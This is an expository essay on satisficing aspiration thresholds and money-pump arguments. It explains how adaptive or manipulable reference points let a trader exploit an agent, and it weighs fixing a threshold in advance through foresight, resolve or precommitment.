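# Fixing an aspiration threshold in advance: protection from exploitation and the cost of ignoring new evidence

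## Aspiration thresholds, reference points and money pumps

An aspiration threshold is the lowest outcome an agent counts as good enough. A house seller who will take any offer of $15,000 or more has one, and so does a firm with a sales target for the year. Satisficing means choosing an option that meets the threshold instead of looking for the best one. In the usual picture in decision theory, by contrast, the agent ranks every option and takes the top one.

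Most accounts of satisficing let the threshold move with experience, so an agent that finds its target out of reach can lower it. If the threshold depends on what the agent holds or on what other people show it, though, a trader may be able to lead the agent through a loop of exchanges, each of which it accepts willingly, until it ends up with what it started with, minus the fees. The agent can protect itself by setting the threshold once and never revising it, but it then has to ignore whatever it learns afterwards.

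### Satisficing and the threshold that adjusts

The classic account is Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon objected that the "economic man" of textbook theory must attach a definite value to every possible outcome and rank all the outcomes consistently, and saw no evidence that people do, or could do, these computations in choices of any complexity. As a simpler alternative, Simon proposed a payoff with only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one.

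The house sale was Simon's own example. With the threshold at $15,000, offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both count as satisfactory, though a sensible seller who had both would prefer the larger. Simon pointed out that a seller often never has both at once, because offers come in a sequence and the seller must accept or reject each before the next arrives. The seller therefore takes the first offer that meets the threshold, without needing to know what later buyers would have paid. This can save a great deal of effort. Simon tried a similar rule on two chess positions, looking only for a line of play that led to a clearly won position. There are about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations sixteen moves ahead, and the rule cut the number to examine to fewer than 100.

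Simon expected the threshold to change over a series of choices, rising when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falling when it struggles to find them. He called this a "vague principle", but it ensures that the search ends, because repeated failure lowers the threshold until some available option meets it. Repeated success raises the threshold until few options qualify. An agent can also respond to failure by searching more widely without changing the threshold, and Simon described agents that rely on this response as more persistent.

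Psychologists already had a formula for the adjustment. Kurt Lewin and colleagues had published what later writers call the attainment-discrepancy model in 1944. In its simplest form it reads:

new threshold = old threshold + *s* × (result − old threshold)

Here *s* is the share of the gap that the agent closes in one step, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the seller's threshold is $15,000, the best offer of the week is $13,000 and *s* is one quarter. The gap is −$2,000, so the threshold falls by $500 to $14,500. If the best offer the following week is also $13,000, the threshold falls by a quarter of the remaining gap, to $14,125. It keeps moving towards $13,000 as long as the best weekly offer stays the same.

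Several fields use the same idea with small variations. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, writes the new threshold as a weighted average of the old threshold and the latest change in a manager's performance, which is the formula above with its terms rearranged. In simulations of complex organisations, the thresholds swung up and down and sometimes fell below zero. A manager with a threshold below zero treats a moderate loss as good enough. Richard Cyert and James March, in their 1963 theory of the firm, also included a term for the performance of comparable firms. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, fitted a model of this kind to listed American companies from 2006 to 2016. Companies in more changeable markets gave less weight to their own past targets and more to their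 own and their peers' recent results.

There is some evidence that people do adjust in this way. Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, found in field data that the old threshold and the gap both influence the new threshold, as earlier laboratory work had reported. van Baal (2026), in *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, applied the idea to shoppers, whose threshold is the most they will pay. Van Baal's opening example is a customer who wants to spend at most 600 euros on a refrigerator. After seeing one for 800 euros, the customer is willing to pay 700, and after a further quote of 1,000 euros, 750. Both steps fit the formula with *s* at one half if the "result" is the lowest price seen so far, which is still 800 after the second quote. An online experiment with more than 400 participants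 supported the general pattern that the ceiling moves towards the lowest known price.

### The threshold as a reference point

A reference point is the state from which an agent measures gains and losses. An aspiration threshold can serve as one because it divides results into successes and failures. As van Baal points out, the threshold differs from a person's idea of a normal or fair price. A shopper whose threshold is a maximum price is willing to buy at or below it, but may turn down a higher price even if it seems fair.

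When the threshold moves, the seller's choices can change. In the first week, with the threshold at $15,000, the seller turns down an offer of $14,300 for the house. Two weeks later, with the threshold at $14,125, the seller accepts the same offer. This may be sensible if the seller learned something about the market from the low offers in between. But the formula has no term for whether an offer is informative, so two low bids from friends of the eventual buyer would have moved the threshold as far as two equally low bids from strangers.

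### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of exchanges, each willingly accepted, that leaves the agent with what it had minus the fees. Philosophers and economists use the idea to test whether a set of preferences is rational. Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955, about an academic and three contracts. In the version in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each higher title costs only $500 in pay. But the $1,000 difference between A and C outweighs the title, so the academic prefers C to A, which makes the preferences circular.

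The academic starts with contract A. A dean offers to swap it for C in return for a $20 bribe, then C for B for another $20, then B for A for $20 more. The academic prefers each new contract to the current one and pays every time. After three swaps the academic has A again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start over. Refusing on principle to pay for any swap would be odd, since someone who prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay at least a small amount to get it.

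Gustafsson thinks this story proves little as it stands. A good money-pump argument must show an otherwise rational agent paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole decision problem in advance. Losing money to someone who knows more than you is not necessarily a sign of irrationality. The academic in the story also treats every offer as if it were the last, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice.

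Foresight defeats the simple version of the money pump. Suppose that only the final swap carries a fee, and write A− for contract A minus that fee. The fee is small enough that the agent prefers A− to B, so it knows that if it accepts B, it will then pay to return to A. It would end up with A−, which it likes less than C. It therefore takes the free swap from A to C, refuses the next swap, to B, and pays nothing.

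Gustafsson then rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The agent holds A, and the trader first offers to stop trading for a small fee, which would leave the agent with A−. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B in exchange for A, and if the agent refuses that too, C in exchange for A. Accepting any offer ends the series. Reasoning back from the end, the agent sees that it would accept the last offer, since it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore effectively a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A− and B, so it pays the fee. It could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers. The agent loses money because its preferences are cyclic, even though it knows everything the trader knows.

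In these cases, Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant while the offers come in. An agent with a moving threshold may not have cyclic preferences at any single moment, but a trader can exploit the change from one moment to the next. A reference-point pump is a money pump that works because the reference point or threshold changes between exchanges. The requirement of advance knowledge applies here too. If a planted low bid takes a seller by surprise, the seller's loss is due to ignorance. To show that the moving threshold itself is at fault, a critic has to show that the agent could foresee both the offers and its own shifts of threshold, and would still pay.

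### Planning for one's later choices

Such an agent's behavior depends on how it treats its own future decisions. An agent chooses naively when it compares all the plans open to it and starts on the one it now likes best, without asking whether it will later abandon that plan. In the simple version of the contract case, a naive agent may set out to get B but, once it has B, pay to move on to A−.

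Sophisticated choice means adopting only plans that one predicts one's later self will carry out. The agent that stopped at C because it foresaw that B would lead to A− was making a sophisticated choice.

Resolute choice means sticking to an earlier plan without being externally bound to it, even when a different act now looks better. A resolute agent that had planned to stop at B would refuse the last swap, even though it prefers A− to B at that moment.

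Precommitment means removing or penalising later options so that the agent will carry out its plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Odysseus, who had his companions tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

Philosophers disagree about resolute choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman among those who hold that a plan can make it rational to act against one's current preference. Gustafsson rejects resoluteness as a way out of money pumps. The dispute matters for thresholds because an agent that keeps an old threshold when a new one looks better is being resolute, unless something outside the agent prevents it from changing the threshold.

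### What the threshold is for

Whether a threshold ought to respond to evidence depends on why the agent has it. A threshold is terminal when reaching it is all the agent wants. Simon's two-valued payoff, taken literally, describes this case. The expected value of a payoff that is either 1 or 0 is the probability of getting 1, so an agent with a terminal threshold picks whatever makes success most likely. With the threshold at $15,000, it would prefer a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of $15,000 and a 40 per cent chance of nothing to a certain $14,999. It would also be indifferent between $16,000 and $25,000.

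An instrumental threshold is a stopping rule that serves some further aim. In *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, Rosenfeld and Kraus describe a shopper who wants to spend as little as possible on a television, including the cost of the search. Prices follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, and each visit to another shop costs 15. The shopper should stop once the best price so far is 789 or less, because one more visit would then be expected to lower the price by less than 15. The threshold of 789 matters only as a means of keeping total spending low, and the same calculation would put it at about 866 if each visit cost 30.

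An instrumental threshold can also change over time without any new evidence. In an appendix, Simon showed that the best acceptance price on any day equals the average price the seller can expect by waiting and choosing well from then on. Suppose the seller has three days, receives one offer each day of $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000 with equal chances, and must accept the offer on the third day. The third day's offer is worth $15,000 on average, so the threshold on the second day is $15,000. Waiting for the second day is worth $16,000 on average, so the threshold on the first day is $16,000. The seller can write down this falling schedule before the first buyer appears, and low bids will not change it.

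Simon noted, however, that this calculation needs almost complete information about the offers to come. A seller without it will start high, watch what comes in and adjust. The seller has good reason to let bids move the threshold, because they are the only evidence about the market, but this also lets anyone who can arrange the bids manipulate the threshold. If the threshold is terminal, the agent can still learn from news about the market how likely it is to succeed, but it has no further aim that a different number could serve better.

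Many real thresholds are hard to set precisely. Simon also defended the two-valued payoff on the grounds that it may approximate a finer scale, on which each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A seller who treats a $15,000 threshold as this kind of approximation still cares somewhat about getting $25,000 instead. A threshold that nobody can move gives such a seller some protection from exploitation by traders, but it may turn out to be badly wrong.

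## How a moving threshold is exploited

The academic with three contracts had circular preferences from the start, but an agent with a moving reference point can trade in a circle even when its preferences at each moment are not circular. *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001) gives an example with only two goods.

They were criticising a theory that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1991. In that theory, people judge a bundle of goods by what they would gain and lose relative to a reference point. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size (loss aversion), and each further unit gained or lost matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity).

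### Trading in a circle

Bundle x contains one unit of good 1 and three of good 2, bundle y contains two of each, and bundle z contains three of good 1 and one of good 2. The agent's reference point is whatever it currently holds. To judge a swap, it values the change in each good as a gain or loss and adds the two values.

| Change in holdings | Value for good 1 | Value for good 2 |
|---|---|---|
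| Lose two units | −14 | −18 |
| Lose one unit | −13 | −10 |
| Gain one unit | +12 | +9 |
| Gain two units | +13 | +17 |

The numbers fit the theory. Losing one unit of good 1 counts as a loss of 13, while gaining one counts as a gain of only 12. Losing a second unit adds only 1 to that loss.

The agent starts with x. Swapping x for y brings one more unit of good 1 (+12) and one less of good 2 (−10), a total of +2, so the agent accepts. Now y is its reference point, and swapping y for z is the same exchange, also worth +2, so the agent accepts again. From z, going back to x means giving up two units of good 1 (−14) and getting two units of good 2 (+17), a total of +3. After three swaps the agent holds x again, although it counted every swap as an improvement. A trader can therefore charge a fee each time, as long as the agent values the fee at less than 2 for each of the first two swaps and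 less than 3 for the last.

The agent's net gain is 7, and it comes from the order in which the agent gains and loses units. The agent gets two units of good 1 one at a time, gaining 12 from each, and later loses 14 by giving up both at once, for a net gain of 10. On good 2, it loses 10 twice and gains back 17, for a net loss of 3.

None of the agent's rankings is circular. Viewed from x, bundle z scores 13 − 18 = −5, so the ranking from best to worst is y, x, z. Viewed from y, the ranking is z, y, x, and viewed from z, it is x, z, y. If the agent kept to any one of these rankings, the loop would stop.

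### A threshold that swings between 90 and 120

An aspiration threshold can produce the same kind of loop with a single quantity, money. In this invented example, an agent chooses whatever gives it the best chance of reaching its threshold, and prefers more money when the chances are equal. It has a guaranteed 100. A trader offers to exchange this for a gamble that pays either 140 or 50 with equal probability, and charges a fee of 1 per exchange, deducted from the agent's final amount.

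While the threshold is 120, the sure 100 cannot reach it. The gamble pays 139 or 49 after a fee of 1 and reaches the threshold half the time, so the agent pays the fee to switch to the gamble. Then the threshold falls to 90. The gamble still succeeds only half the time, but the sure amount, now 98 after a second fee of 1, would succeed for certain. The agent pays that fee to switch back, completing one cycle with a loss of 2.

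If the two thresholds stay at 90 and 120, the loop eventually ends. After five rounds, the sure amount has fallen to 90, which just meets the lower threshold. In the sixth round, the threshold rises to 120 and the agent pays an eleventh fee for the gamble, which now pays 129 or 39. When the threshold drops back to 90, switching back would leave the agent with a sure 88, which is below the threshold, so it keeps the gamble. The agent started with an amount that was certain to meet the lower threshold and now has only an even chance of meeting it.

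An agent with an instrumental threshold, or with the tie-breaker above, is worse off after every round. If the threshold is strictly terminal, the agent does not care about money even as a tie-breaker, so 98 is as good as 100 when the threshold is 90. Such an agent loses nothing it cares about in the first five rounds and is harmed only in the sixth.

The loop need not end if the thresholds fall with the agent's wealth. Suppose the high threshold is always 20 above the sure amount left after fees, and the low one 10 below it. After one round the sure amount is 98, the gamble pays 138 or 48, and the thresholds are 118 and 88. Every figure has dropped by 2, so every comparison comes out as before and the agent pays again. Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, calls a pump strong if it returns both parties to exactly the situation they started from without any lottery being drawn. Apart from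 the fees, this loop is strong, because the agent always sells the gamble back before the draw. Armstrong notes that the trader can repeat a strong pump until the agent runs out of cash or its preferences change.

### What moves the threshold

The example does not specify why the threshold moves. It could move because of what the agent holds, what the trader shows it, or real news about what is achievable.

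Holdings can change a person's preferences quickly. Munro and Sugden cite an experiment by Jack Knetsch, published in 1989, which gave some people a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar. A few minutes later both groups could swap, and people tended to prefer whatever they already had. Other reference points, such as habit, move more slowly. Munro and Sugden describe someone who buys a newspaper every morning and is on the way to buy one. The paper would be a gain relative to this person's current possessions, but going without it would be a loss relative to habit. They think possessions are the better reference point for someone trading over a short period, for instance in shares, and habit the better one for repeated consumption. If habit sets the reference point, a trader exploiting the agent would have to wait after each swap until the agent was used to its new bundle.

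People are unlikely to go through the 90/120 loop just because of what they hold. They would have to aim high whenever they held the sure amount and low whenever they held the gamble, and so always prefer the option they did not have. Knetsch's subjects instead tended to prefer what they already had.

A trader who controls what the agent sees can easily produce the swing. Suppose the agent follows the adjustment formula from Lewin and colleagues, closes half the gap at each step, and treats the last figure the trader showed it as the "result". With the threshold at 90, the trader mentions a client who made 150, and the threshold rises halfway to that figure, to 120. After selling the gamble, the trader mentions another client who made only 60, and the threshold falls halfway, back to 90. The same two stories work in every round. Both may be true, since the trader only has to choose when to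 tell them.

Real evidence can also justify moving a threshold. Van Baal describes economic models of shoppers who don't know what prices to expect and learn from each quote. In Rothschild's 1974 model, the highest price worth accepting is often the price the shopper expects to get by continuing to search, plus the cost of the next visit. A run of high quotes leads the shopper to expect higher prices at the remaining shops, so the highest price worth accepting should rise.

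A response to evidence can look just like a money pump from the outside. An investor who sells shares after bad news and buys them back after good news ends up with the same shares, minus two fees. But both trades may have been sensible given what the investor knew, and the broker did not arrange the news. If the broker knew the news in advance, the investor lost to someone better informed, which Gustafsson does not count as a sign of irrationality. One way to tell evidence from manipulation is to ask whether the agent would have seen a different figure if the market had been different. A quote from an independent shop would have changed with the market, but the trader would have found a client with 150 and a client with 60 for the two stories in almost any market.

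### Foresight

Both loops assume that the agent is myopic. In Munro and Sugden's model, traders ignore how a trade will change their own reference point. There is some evidence for this assumption, as George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler found in 1995 that people sometimes fail to predict how their preferences will change once they own something.

Foresight protects the agent with the three bundles, as it did in the simple contract case, provided that the agent judges final results from what it holds when it chooses. Once it has y, it knows that accepting z would lead it back to x. From y, returning to x scores −13 + 9 = −4, so it refuses z. It knows in advance that it will refuse, so it accepts the first swap and stops at y, which it already preferred to x.

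Foresight also stops the 90/120 loop. With the threshold at 120, the agent foresees that if it buys the gamble, its threshold will fall and it will buy the sure amount back. It would then have 98, which is no closer to 120 than the 100 it already has, so it keeps the 100.

The money pump that exploits agents with foresight comes from Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. It begins with an offer to stop trading for a fee. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume that preferences stay the same, so their proof does not directly apply to a moving reference point. The pump fails against the agent with the three bundles. As long as this agent refuses offers, it still holds x and ranks the bundles y, x, z from best to worst. It would refuse z, accept y, and have no reason to pay the trader to leave.

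A trader can get round this if they can move the threshold without making a trade. Suppose the agent again has a sure 100 and a threshold of 90. It knows that the trader is about to tell the story of the client with 150, that its threshold will then rise to 120, and that it will buy the gamble. It also knows that the trader will not offer to take the gamble back. Under the agent's present threshold, the gamble would replace certain success with an even chance of success. If the trader offers to leave for a fee of 1, the agent accepts and ends up with 99. It could have kept 100 by refusing both the fee and the gamble, but it cannot count on its later self to refuse the gamble. It would pay as much as 10, since 90 still meets its present threshold.

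The agent foresees every offer and every shift of its own threshold, as Gustafsson requires, and still pays a fee. The fee is smaller than the loss over several loops, but ignorance of what is coming no longer explains why the agent pays it.

### Memory

A common objection is that money pumps work only on agents with no memory. An agent that remembers starting with 100 will notice that something has gone wrong when it is asked to pay to get back to less than 100. It could then refuse any exchange that would complete a loop at a loss.

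Gustafsson's arguments do rule this out. They rely on the assumption that only the options still open to the agent should affect its choice, so what it could have had earlier is irrelevant. Gustafsson defends this assumption by comparing the lost opportunity to a sunk cost, money already spent that no later decision can recover. On this view, paying for something one could keep for free is irrational, but paying for it after the free option is gone need not be.

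The last exchange in the gamble example supports this view. The agent's threshold is 90, and it holds a gamble that pays 139 or 49 with equal probability. For a fee of 1, it can have a sure 98. If it refuses because it remembers having had 100, it saves the fee but accepts an even chance of falling below its threshold, which is a poor choice by its own standard at that moment.

But memory can also help an agent predict what comes next, and Gustafsson does not object to that. After one round, the agent has evidence that the trader will again mention the client with 150 and offer the gamble. It can then reason as the agent with foresight does and refuse the second round. It may also refuse in order to discourage the trader from coming back, since that reason also concerns the future. An agent that remembers can therefore avoid most of the damage without treating its past losses as a reason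 in themselves, though it may still be exploited in the first round.

In the discussion of *Money pumping*, Armstrong considers one such trade, in which somebody pays to get rid of an uncertainty that makes them nervous. Armstrong says most people feel at the time that they have bought a service, but feel afterwards that someone has pumped them for money, especially if it happens again.

The adjustment formula gives older figures rapidly shrinking weight. When the agent closes half the gap each time, the latest figure has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. This is why the trader's same two stories keep working. If the agent instead gave equal weight to every figure it had ever heard, the alternating 150s and 60s would pull its threshold towards 105. The sure amount would then always be too small, and the agent would buy the gamble once and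 keep it. The trader would still have talked it into a gamble, but could not keep charging it to switch back and forth.

### How far real shoppers can be moved

Van Baal's experiment measured how far people's thresholds move when they see new prices. The 428 subjects came from a market-research panel of people aged 15 to 79, and each went through eight simulated shopping situations, 3,424 in all. In each situation they had 600 euros of experimental money and could buy an unnamed good that they could resell for a stated 100 or 400 euros. Each visit to a new seller cost 5 or 20 euros. Subjects who finished with more money had a better chance of winning one of fifteen 20-euro shopping vouchers. Subjects bought the good in all but 80 of the situations.

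Van Baal asked subjects for their reservation price, the most they would pay at that moment, before the first visit and again after each price they turned down. The method was one that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak introduced in 1964. The subject names a maximum price, and the computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the maximum, the subject buys at the drawn price, and otherwise there is no sale. Subjects do best to name their true maximum, because they may miss a good deal if they name a lower price or have to accept a bad one if they name a higher price. Van Baal blocked these random purchases in the eight main situations so that they would not cut the searches short, but allowed them in three extra rounds to keep the method credible.

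Reservation prices rose by 35 cents for every euro by which the lowest price a subject had seen exceeded them, and fell by 78 cents for every euro by which it was below them. Subjects also tended to lower their reservation prices a little at every step, whatever they saw. By van Baal's estimates, someone with a reservation price of 300 euros who had seen nothing cheaper than 340 would raise it only to about 305, while someone with the same reservation price who had seen a price of 260 would lower it to about 260. The 78-cent figure is less certain than the 35-cent one. After allowing for repeated answers from the same people, van Baal could not rule out that reservation prices fell all the way to the lower price, and the difference between the upward and downward rates was only weakly significant.

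These results show that sellers can move a buyer's threshold in a way they could exploit, but they do not show a cycle, because subjects bought each good at most once and never traded it back to a seller. Van Baal's model also leaves little room for a cycle within one search, because the reservation price follows the lowest price seen so far, which can only fall. Once a shopper has seen 260, a later quote of 500 does not raise the reservation price. A seller can gain by ensuring the shopper sees high prices first, but only until a low one turns up.

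Part of the upward movement may also have been sensible. Subjects did not know what the other sellers charged, so they could learn from each price how likely they were to find a better one. Van Baal compared the adaptive model with one in which the reservation price depends on the average and spread of the prices seen, the cost of search and the number of visits, as it does in theories of rational search. The adaptive model fitted better, but van Baal does not regard the comparison as conclusive and says that the results show how reservation prices change but not why. The subjects were also not spending their own money, and van Baal calls for a field study.

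Van Baal responds to the worry about exploitation by arguing that competition protects buyers. Where several sellers compete, a shopper is likely to come across a low price, and reservation prices respond more strongly to low prices than to high ones. Sellers can profit from the upward movement of reservation prices where competition is weak or they collude. This is a reasonable defence for someone comparing refrigerators in several independent shops. It is much weaker for an agent that gets all its information from one trader, like the one with the gamble, because no rival shows it a different figure.

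### Do such cycles occur?

Munro and Sugden doubted that people trade in cycles. If reference points adjust within minutes and preferences allow cycles, people should trade goods endlessly, slowed only by the cost of trading. They accepted that fashion may show something similar over long periods, but did not find such trading credible as a normal feature of behaviour. They also knew of no evidence for cycles of the kind in their example.

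They also had a psychological reason. People are reluctant to give up what they have, and every step of a cycle requires them to do so. In the example, the agent overcomes this reluctance only because losing a second unit of good 1 hurts so little after losing the first. If each further unit lost hurt more than the one before, losing two units would lower the score by more than 26, twice the reduction for losing one. The swap from z back to x would then score below 17 − 26 = −9, and the agent would refuse it.

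Munro and Sugden therefore proposed a theory with a condition that excludes cycles. If an agent could get from x to another bundle through a series of exchanges it would willingly make, judging each from what it holds at the time, then it must not strictly prefer x once it holds the new bundle. It may be indifferent between the two, but a stricter version of the condition rules out even a willingness to go back.

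They also constructed a family of preferences that meets the condition. In this family, the agent's rankings still change with its holdings, but each exchange it strictly prefers moves it up a single long-run ranking, so a series of such exchanges cannot return it to where it started. An agent that meets the condition and trades at fixed prices moves towards holdings it would not want to exchange once it had them. A related condition in Sagi's *Anchored preference relations* (2006) is meant to rule out choosing one of two options and regretting the choice once that option has become the reference point.

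Munro and Sugden defend their condition partly on the grounds that people in markets would learn not to have preferences that others could exploit. That is plausible for experienced traders, but it is an assumption about people's preferences and need not hold for every agent. The condition also covers only changes in preference that come from the agent's own holdings. Even if the agent with the gamble met the condition in full, with preferences that never depended on what it held, the trader would still take it round the loop with the two stories.

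## How a fixed threshold stops the cycle, and what it leaves exposed

The trader with the two stories makes money because the agent's threshold rises to 120 before one exchange and falls to 90 before the next. If the threshold stays at 90, the agent keeps its sure 100 and pays nothing, since the gamble has only an even chance of reaching the threshold. If the threshold stays at 120, the agent pays a fee of 1 for the gamble and then refuses to sell it back, because the sure amount can never reach 120. Either way, the trader collects at most one fee. An agent whose threshold stays at 90 also has no reason to pay the trader to leave, because it knows it will turn down the gamble.

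### Why the agent cannot return to where it started

The same protection holds for any fixed reference point, and the proof is short. Suppose the agent judges everything from one reference point and gives each possible position a score. A position is everything the agent has, meaning its goods and whatever money is left after fees. The agent pays for an exchange only if the new position, with the fee already taken off, scores higher than the old one. Its score therefore rises with every paid exchange:

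score of 1st position < score of 2nd position < score of 3rd position < …

Every exchange the agent makes raises its score. If a series of exchanges brought it back to goods it held before, it would have the same goods but less money, because it paid fees along the way. That position cannot score higher than the earlier one, so the agent never completes the loop. If there are three bundles in all, including the one the agent starts with, the trader can collect at most two fees.

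The proof also works without numbers, as long as the agent's ranking is transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers y to x and z to y also prefers z to x. Munro and Sugden assume that preferences viewed from any single reference point are transitive. They point out that this rules out cycles while the reference point stays fixed, but does not settle whether cycles can occur when the exchanges themselves move it.

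A fixed threshold also limits the agent's total loss. The gains from successive exchanges add up to the difference between the last score and the first, and if fees count on the same scale, total fees cannot exceed that difference. With the moving reference point in the three-bundle example, the agent counted a gain of 7 in every round, and the number of rounds was unlimited.

The proof assumes that the scores stay the same. An agent that scores options by their chance of reaching 120 will change its scores when its beliefs about those chances change, even if the threshold stays fixed. A trader who convinces the agent on Monday that the gamble is sound, and on Tuesday that it is worthless, can still sell it the gamble and buy it back for less. The agent loses because the trader misled it about the odds, which a fixed threshold cannot prevent.

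### The date of fixing decides the outcome

In the three-bundle example, the agent can fix its reference point at x, y or z, depending on which bundle it holds at the time. The table gives the scores in each case, using the same values for gains and losses as before.

| Reference point fixed at | Score of x | Score of y | Score of z | Best bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | −5 | y |
| y | −4 | 0 | 2 | z |
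| z | 3 | −4 | 0 | x |

Suppose an agent holds x and meets a trader who offers y, then z, then x again. If the agent fixed its reference point at x, it accepts y and refuses everything after that. If it fixed its reference point earlier, when it held y, it accepts y, then z, and refuses to go back to x. If it fixed its reference point when it held z, x is already its favourite bundle and it refuses every offer. The agent never cycles, but it ends up with a different bundle in each case, after paying one fee, two fees or none.

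The proof gives no reason to prefer one date to another. Munro and Sugden define a reflexive optimum as a bundle that the agent ranks first when that bundle is its reference point. It would be a natural reference point to fix, because an agent that held it would want nothing else on offer. Munro and Sugden show that at least one exists for an agent that meets their conditions and can trade freely within a budget. The three-bundle example has none, as the table shows.

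A trader who knows that an agent is about to fix its reference point has one last opportunity. A few minutes of ownership can change what people prefer, as in Knetsch's experiment, so the trader could lend the agent y beforehand, and the agent would then want z permanently. Similarly, an agent that fixes its threshold just after hearing about the client who made 150 will be stuck with 120. The trader can do this only once, but the agent cannot correct the result later.

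### Three ways to keep a threshold fixed

An agent may decide on a threshold of 90 today and find tomorrow that it wants 120. Suppose it has a sure 100, and the trader offers a gift of 5 to anyone who attends a sales talk. The agent knows that the talk will raise its threshold to 120 and that it will then want to pay 1 for the gamble rather than keep 105, which would fall short. As before, it prefers more money when the chances of success are equal. Judged by a threshold of 90, the best plan is to take the gift and refuse the gamble, which leaves it with 105. Staying at home with 100 is second best. Taking the gift and buying the gamble is worst, because the agent would end up with either 144 or 54, and 54 is below the threshold.

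Peter Hammond described a choice with the same structure in 1976, and Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* uses it to compare approaches to planning. A person's first preference is to take a drug for a while and then stop, their second is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. But after starting, they will prefer to continue. A naive chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and never starts, while a resolute chooser starts and stops in time.

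The agent with the 100 can protect itself by external binding. It might pay a notary 2 to lock up its money until the trader has left. With the money locked up, it could attend the talk and finish with 103. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, regards such payments as a subtler kind of money pump, since a resolute person could get the same result for free. Binding can also have drawbacks that aren't financial. Someone who throws out all their wine to avoid drinking it may seem inhospitable to guests. In other cases, there may be no suitable way to bind oneself. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, points out that persistent procrastinators can put off binding themselves as well.

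With foresight alone, the agent stays at home and finishes with 100. Its threshold can still change, but it avoids the situation in which a change would do harm. It also forgoes the gift of 5. As Etchart-Vincent points out, the best available plan may be among those that a sophisticated chooser rules out.

Resolve gives the best result, 105, but the agent must refuse the gamble when it wants to take it. Etchart-Vincent doubts that this is always possible and describes the mental effort it takes. George Ainslie argued in 1986 that people manage it by making private rules for themselves. Each breach of such a rule sets a precedent that makes the next one easier, so a person has a reason to resist even a small temptation. A definite number such as 90 suits this kind of rule because a breach is obvious.

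### The dispute over resolve

An agent that still wants only 90 after the talk needs no resolve, because it prefers to keep its 105. The philosophical dispute is about an agent that has come to want 120 but still acts on the old threshold.

McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice in a 1990 book, argued that this can be rational because both the earlier and the later self gain. In the example, 105 and 100 both fall short of the threshold of 120, but 105 is still more money, so the later self agrees with the earlier self that resolve has worked out better than staying at home would have. *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter on this theory, adds that coordinating choices over time saves resources that the agent values both when it plans and when it acts. The notary's fee of 2 is one such resource.

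Gustafsson replies that this reason no longer applies by the time the agent has to act. Staying at home is no longer an option, so the agent must choose between 105 and the gamble, and by its present standard the gamble is better. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. In one, the agent acts against its own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. In another, the agent cares about keeping to its plans for their own sake. Gustafsson questions this because having once decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it now.

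In a third version, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it no longer wants to deviate. Gustafsson answers that if an agent has to replace its preferences to escape exploitation, something was wrong with the original ones. A defender of fixed thresholds can accept this, because the original preferences belonged to an agent that let a sales talk reset its threshold, and the case for a fixed threshold is that an agent should not do that.

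*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) takes a position between these two. It accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but denies that rationality requires resolve. On this view, whether an act is rational depends on the agent's situation when it acts, not on how well its acts fit together over time.

McClennen and Gauthier defended resolve on more general grounds. They held that a rational agent deliberates in whichever way serves its concerns best, even if this sometimes leads to an act that doesn't serve them best. A thought experiment by Gregory Kavka, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows what this view can require. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you would receive the money before the time came to drink the toxin. Someone who always chooses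 the best act knows that they won't drink it, so they can't form the intention and don't get the money. A resolute person can form the intention, but then has to drink the toxin for no further benefit. McClennen and Gauthier concluded that drinking it is rational, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

Andreou argues that some benefits are out of reach for anyone who cannot commit to an option they will later like less. This is a reply to the worry that commitment is redundant if you will prefer the option anyway and irrational if you will not. Someone who wants to save for retirement may prefer, each month, to start the next month. At every stage this person would rather save a little every month than never save, but without restraint they never save. Andreou's arguments suggest that resolve can be rational in such cases. Paying to bind oneself would then be "needlessly roundabout",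 and only irrationally irresolute people would need to do it.

Both sides can agree that the resolute agent finishes with more than the sophisticated one. They disagree about whether this makes it rational to refuse the gamble at the time. Resolve is easy to defend in the example because the trader's story contained no evidence about what the agent could achieve, but it would be harder if real evidence had moved the threshold.

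### The self-torturer

The best-known argument for deciding in advance where to stop comes from *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990). Quinn imagined a man attached to an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he can try all the settings, and then he must decide whether to move up by one. Each step up earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. But the highest settings are excruciating, and he would rather be at 0 with nothing than at 1,000 with $10 million.

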